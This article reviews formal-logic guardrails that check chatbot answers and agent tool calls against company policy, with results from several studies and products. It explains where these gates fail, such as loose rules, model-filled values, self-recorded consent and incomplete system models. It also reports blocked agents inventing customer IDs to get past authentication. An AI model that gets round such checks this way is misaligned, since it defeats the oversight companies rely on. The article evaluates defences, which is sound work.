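| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| NoTranslations | The policy's variables can't express the statement |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail that the claim is false |
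| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent with the rules and premises but doesn't follow from them |

The service tests for Impossible before Valid, which prevents vacuous approvals. The test also exposes errors in the rules. An airline's policy gave no refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage made an exception for passengers denied boarding. The translation turned these into two unconditional rules, so when asked about a passenger denied boarding, the service returned Impossible and the two conflicting rules.

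The service treats only Valid as approval and fails closed on every other result. It has no separate result for when the solver returns unknown, which can happen with integer multiplication. The closest is TooComplex, which also covers inputs that would take too long to process.

Three language models translate each exchange separately to guard against mistranslation. The solver compares their formulas by meaning, so differences in how they are written don't matter. A translation's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply it, and by default all three must agree. If one model turned the chatbot's "no" into "the visitor may enter", the correct version would score two thirds and the service would report TranslationAmbiguous. This check misses a mistake that all three models make, perhaps because a variable has a misleading description.

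### What 99.4 percent "soundness" measures

In logic, a sound check never approves a wrong answer. An and colleagues define soundness differently, as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. They tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, of which 377 were correct. The other 186 had wrong, missing or contradictory conditions, or concerned questions that the document doesn't answer. Nobody had corrected the translated policies beforehand. Three runs gave 1,689 decisions, of which 10 (0.6 percent) were wrong approvals, so the service's soundness by this definition was 99.4 percent.

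The service approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct, for a precision of 94.4 percent. The data contained 1,131 correct answers, so its recall was 14.9 percent. The table compares the service with other methods on the same data, and the last row shows how a check that approves nothing would score.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Precision | Recall | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
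| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree, no solver | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 89.2% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 100% |

An and colleagues chose their measure after talking to customers whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day and who want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone reading an approved answer needs to know the precision, which is the share of approvals that are correct, and by that measure the service is only two points ahead of the three language-model judges. Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If only one answer in ten were correct and the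 service's error rates stayed the same, about half of its approvals would be wrong, but its "soundness" would still be 98.4 percent.

The solver's verdict is exact for a given translation, so the wrong approvals almost certainly come from errors in translating the policy or the exchange. Several hours spent correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy by hand raised recall from 25 to 45.5 percent and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. However, the test had only 18 incorrect answers, and a service that wrongly approved one in ten would still approve none of the 18 about 15 percent of the time. About two thirds of the test questions had also been available during the corrections.

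A chatbot can also use the findings to revise a rejected answer. With policies from six businesses, the share of approved answers rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds of revision, as judged by the service itself. Each round is another chance for the service to approve a bad answer. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to one of 14 questions that the document did not cover, while the three language-model judges approved answers to nine. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

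### Agents and permissive tools

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because a bad tool call may pay out money before anyone reads it. Researchers often test agents on τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which simulate customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent receives the company's policy as text and tools for tasks such as looking up orders and cancelling flights. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some of these tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, the cancellation succeeds without an error.

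The benchmarks therefore measure how well the model itself follows the rules, and they leave many violations for any gate in front of the tools to catch. Such a gate would help a company less if its booking system already refuses to cancel non-refundable tickets.

### Agent-C and rules about order

Some rules depend on the order of events, such as the rule that an agent must identify a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks such rules with Z3 before each tool call. A developer writes the rules in a small language with five main forms: Before, After, Seq (one call followed by another), Forall and Exists. Agent-C translates them into first-order logic over the positions in a log of tool calls. The customer rule then says that for every position where the agent opens an order, there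 is an earlier position where a customer lookup succeeded and returned that order's owner.

The language also includes text and whole-number multiplication, which makes the problem undecidable in general. For example, a rule can require the log to contain a call whose arguments solve a polynomial equation, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no program can determine for every such equation whether those arguments exist. Customer-service rules are much simpler, but Z3 can still fail to answer, so Agent-C stops it after two minutes.

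The query contains the log so far, the proposed call, the rules and the condition that the log ends at some point. Agent-C allows the call if the answer is sat, meaning at least one continuation of the log follows all the rules. Requiring every continuation to follow them would block almost every call, because an agent could always break a rule later. On any other answer, including a timeout, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error rather than allowing an unapproved call.

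For Before and Forall rules, a sat answer means that the call breaks none of them, because no later action can repair a breach such as opening an order without identifying the customer. For a rule that requires a later action, sat means only that the agent can still comply. If a shop requires the agent to charge the price difference after every exchange, the query for the exchange is satisfiable because the agent could still make the charge. But the agent may stop first, or the customer's card may fail. If the agent tries to finish without charging, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the shop has already sent out the more expensive item.

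When a query leaves some facts open, Agent-C's gate allows a call if at least one possible value of those facts keeps the rules, whereas a gate that needs unsat on a violation query allows it only if no possible value breaks them. Agent-C reduces the risk of allowing a call that breaks the rules by looking up facts such as an order's owner in the shop's database before each check. It assumes that no other program changes those facts in the meantime. If a solver bug produces a false sat, Agent-C's gate can let a bad call through, while a false unsat only blocks a good one. These effects are reversed for a violation query.

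### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues ran 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks three times each. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and the percentage in which it also completed the task. AgentSpec is an earlier guardrail that also checks calls against formal rules.

| Agent | Shop: followed policy | Shop: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
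|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

Every model completed more tasks with Agent-C than without any guardrail. Agent-C did worse in only one comparison, on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. The model completed 35.8 percent of them with Agent-C and 38.7 percent with AgentSpec, but with AgentSpec it broke the policy in about a fifth of all tasks. Agent-C also increased this model's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds. In 17 further shop tasks, the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in five of them on its own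 and in none with Agent-C.

The 100 percent scores follow from Agent-C's design as long as the rules express the policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to the PayPal account of a customer who had paid by credit card. Agent-C blocks such a call with a rule that the refund's payment method must match the order's or have "gift_card" in its name. The rule also accepts gift cards that don't exist or belong to someone else, so the refund tool has to catch those cases.

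Some actions need the customer's explicit approval, and Agent-C has a tool that records it. Since the agent calls this tool itself, a rule can check whether the agent recorded an approval but not whether the customer gave one.

### A missing rule lets calls through

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, also put Z3 in front of an agent's tools and allow a call if Z3 returns sat. Their formulas describe the current request using constants, lists of options and true/false conditions, and do not include a log of earlier calls. A language model reads the conversation and the proposed call and fills in the values. If Z3 returns unsat, the gate blocks the call and gives the agent the conflicting rules. The agent may then revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user. Winston and colleagues do not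 specify what happens if Z3 returns unknown.

They translated the airline's 1,242-word policy in four ways. When a language model wrote the formulas directly, the result was full of syntax errors. Feeding Z3's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the 50 to 60 lines it produced left out many essential rules. Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool gave about 600 lines, which covered around 95 percent of the policy according to a language-model judge. Still, some rules were too loose. One of them allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid it afterwards. For a customer who booked three days ago, the query is then:

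- if the customer booked within 24 hours, the customer may cancel
- the customer did not book within 24 hours
- the customer may cancel

This is satisfiable because the first line implies nothing about later bookings, so the gate allowed the cancellation. A check that required the rules to entail "the customer may cancel" would have blocked it, since the rules are also consistent with "the customer may not cancel". Automated Reasoning checks would return Satisfiable, not Valid, for the same claim. A one-way rule therefore lets violations through when the solver tests for consistency, but causes no wrong approvals when it tests for entailment. Winston and colleagues fixed such rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark and looking for calls that should have failed.

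With the corrected rules, 29 percent of the gated agent's calls that changed data were invalid, compared with roughly half for the same agent without the gate. The gated agent also made fewer correct calls. Its success rate on the 50 tasks was slightly higher, and its results were more consistent, with the share of tasks that succeeded four times in a row 26 percent below the share that succeeded once, compared with 40 percent below without the gate. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and the test covered only the airline.

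Letting a language model fill in the values for Z3 to check creates another weakness. If a customer falsely claims to have booked this morning and the model uses that claim, Z3 checks the wrong case. Agent-C avoids this for facts in the company's database by looking them up.

### How often translations are right

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports results for a related task, translating plain-language descriptions into a formal language for planning problems. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o wrote well-formed problems 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent had the intended meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2 percent. These figures may not carry over to company policies, because a planning problem counts as correct only if the whole translation matches, while an engineer can review a policy one rule at a time. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer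 models probably do better.

Kamath and colleagues got better results when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules in Agent-C's language. The agent scored exactly as it did with the handwritten rules, with full compliance and 42.1 percent of tasks completed. The test used one small model, Qwen3-8B, in one domain. The model-written rules differed from the handwritten ones, often by including extra checks, and such differences affect benchmark scores only if some task triggers them.

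A proof can cover part of the translation from policy to checker. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then writes a checking program in Lean, with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors in the checker, but if the model misread the policy when writing the specification, the proof still succeeds and the checker enforces the wrong rule.

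### Many rules need no solver

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested how much of a policy ordinary program code can enforce, using the rules from benchmarks for an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Of the 126 rules that apply to the agent's behaviour, code can enforce 93, or 74 percent. For 88 of those, a simple check is enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five need simple rules about the order of events or where information may flow.

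No formula captures the other 33 rules well. They require an agent to keep a neutral tone, avoid making things up, follow a conversational procedure or use common sense. The airline's agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a company could replace this with a stricter rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

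When the rules were only in the agent's instructions, between 20 and 78 percent of tasks included at least one violation of an enforceable rule. GPT-4o broke a rule in 52 percent of the airline tasks and GPT-5 in 20 percent. With the checks in place, the rate is zero by construction, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. Hong and colleagues did not measure it separately. The zero rate covers only the rules they implemented, which for medical records means 23 of the 34 enforceable ones. Most of the other 11 required medical knowledge that the researchers did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Language models also wrote the medical policy.

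With the checks, the share of tasks that the agents completed rose from 59 to 72 percent for the car assistant and from 59 to 67 percent for medical records. On the airline tasks it rose from 36 to 48 percent with GPT-4o and from 68 to 70 percent with GPT-5, but these differences could be due to chance.

Simple checks also have gaps. Hong and colleagues checked ticket ownership by adding a customer ID parameter to the cancellation tool and comparing it with the ID on the ticket. If the agent fills in this parameter, a match shows only that the agent supplied the owner's ID, not that the person in the chat is the owner. Agent-C's rule is stronger here because it requires the ID to come from an earlier successful lookup.

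### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, another Amazon product for agents, uses automated reasoning mainly to check the rules themselves. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the service, which is in preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and staff approve them. Greenlight flags conflicting rules and looks for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Staff can also see which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, much as a developer can compare two versions of a Cedar policy.

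Once staff approve the rules, a gateway or sandbox applies them to every tool call. It runs outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't change the rules. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations that the company has not allowed. Help Net Security doesn't name the logic, say what happens if the reasoning runs out of time, or give error rates.

A proof of this kind covers only the rules and connections in Greenlight's model of the company's systems. Suppose Greenlight proves that an agent has no path to the payroll database, but its model omits the fact that an approved tool forwards certain requests there. The proof is correct for the model, yet the agent can still read the payroll. Drafting rules from past tool calls is also risky, because an unnoticed violation could become a permission unless the person approving the draft spots it.

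### Whether blocked agents finish their tasks

Agent-C and the checks by Hong and colleagues both left agents at least as useful as before. A study described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found the opposite. On τ-bench, an enforcement system blocked up to 94 percent of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often invented customer IDs to get past the authentication check. The system blocked those calls too, and the agents kept trying new IDs until the task failed.

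The study's two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are fairly small and would have failed some of these tasks without any blocking. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the even smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42 percent of the shop tasks with Agent-C. How each system handles a blocked call may matter more. Agent-C has the model generate a replacement, while the checks by Hong and colleagues return a message explaining which rule the call broke. After reading the agents' logs, Hong and colleagues concluded that such messages probably help agents find a permitted way to finish.

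Another hypothesis in the survey, which no one has tested, is that agents rarely see refusals in training, so each block puts them in a less familiar situation, where they make more mistakes. The survey also cites a benchmark on which the best agent finished fewer than 40 percent of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, even with no system blocking its actions.

The survey rates the evidence for nine claims about agent safety using GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven receive the lowest grade, Very Low, which means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. These include the translation accuracy of 24.8 to 34.2 percent, the 100 percent compliance of Agent-C and AgentSpec in narrow domains, and the low completion rate after blocking. The completion rate comes from one study of one benchmark, with no confidence intervals.

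Agent-C's grade concerns how well its measured results carry over to other settings. Its guarantee about the encoded rules comes from a proof, so more experiments would mainly test whether the rules express the policy and whether the agent remains useful.

The two other claims are graded Moderate, the highest grade given. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a large safety benchmark. The other is that language models write well-formed formulas of temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, more than 90 percent of the time. Neither claim is evidence that the formulas have the right meaning or that a gate built on them works.
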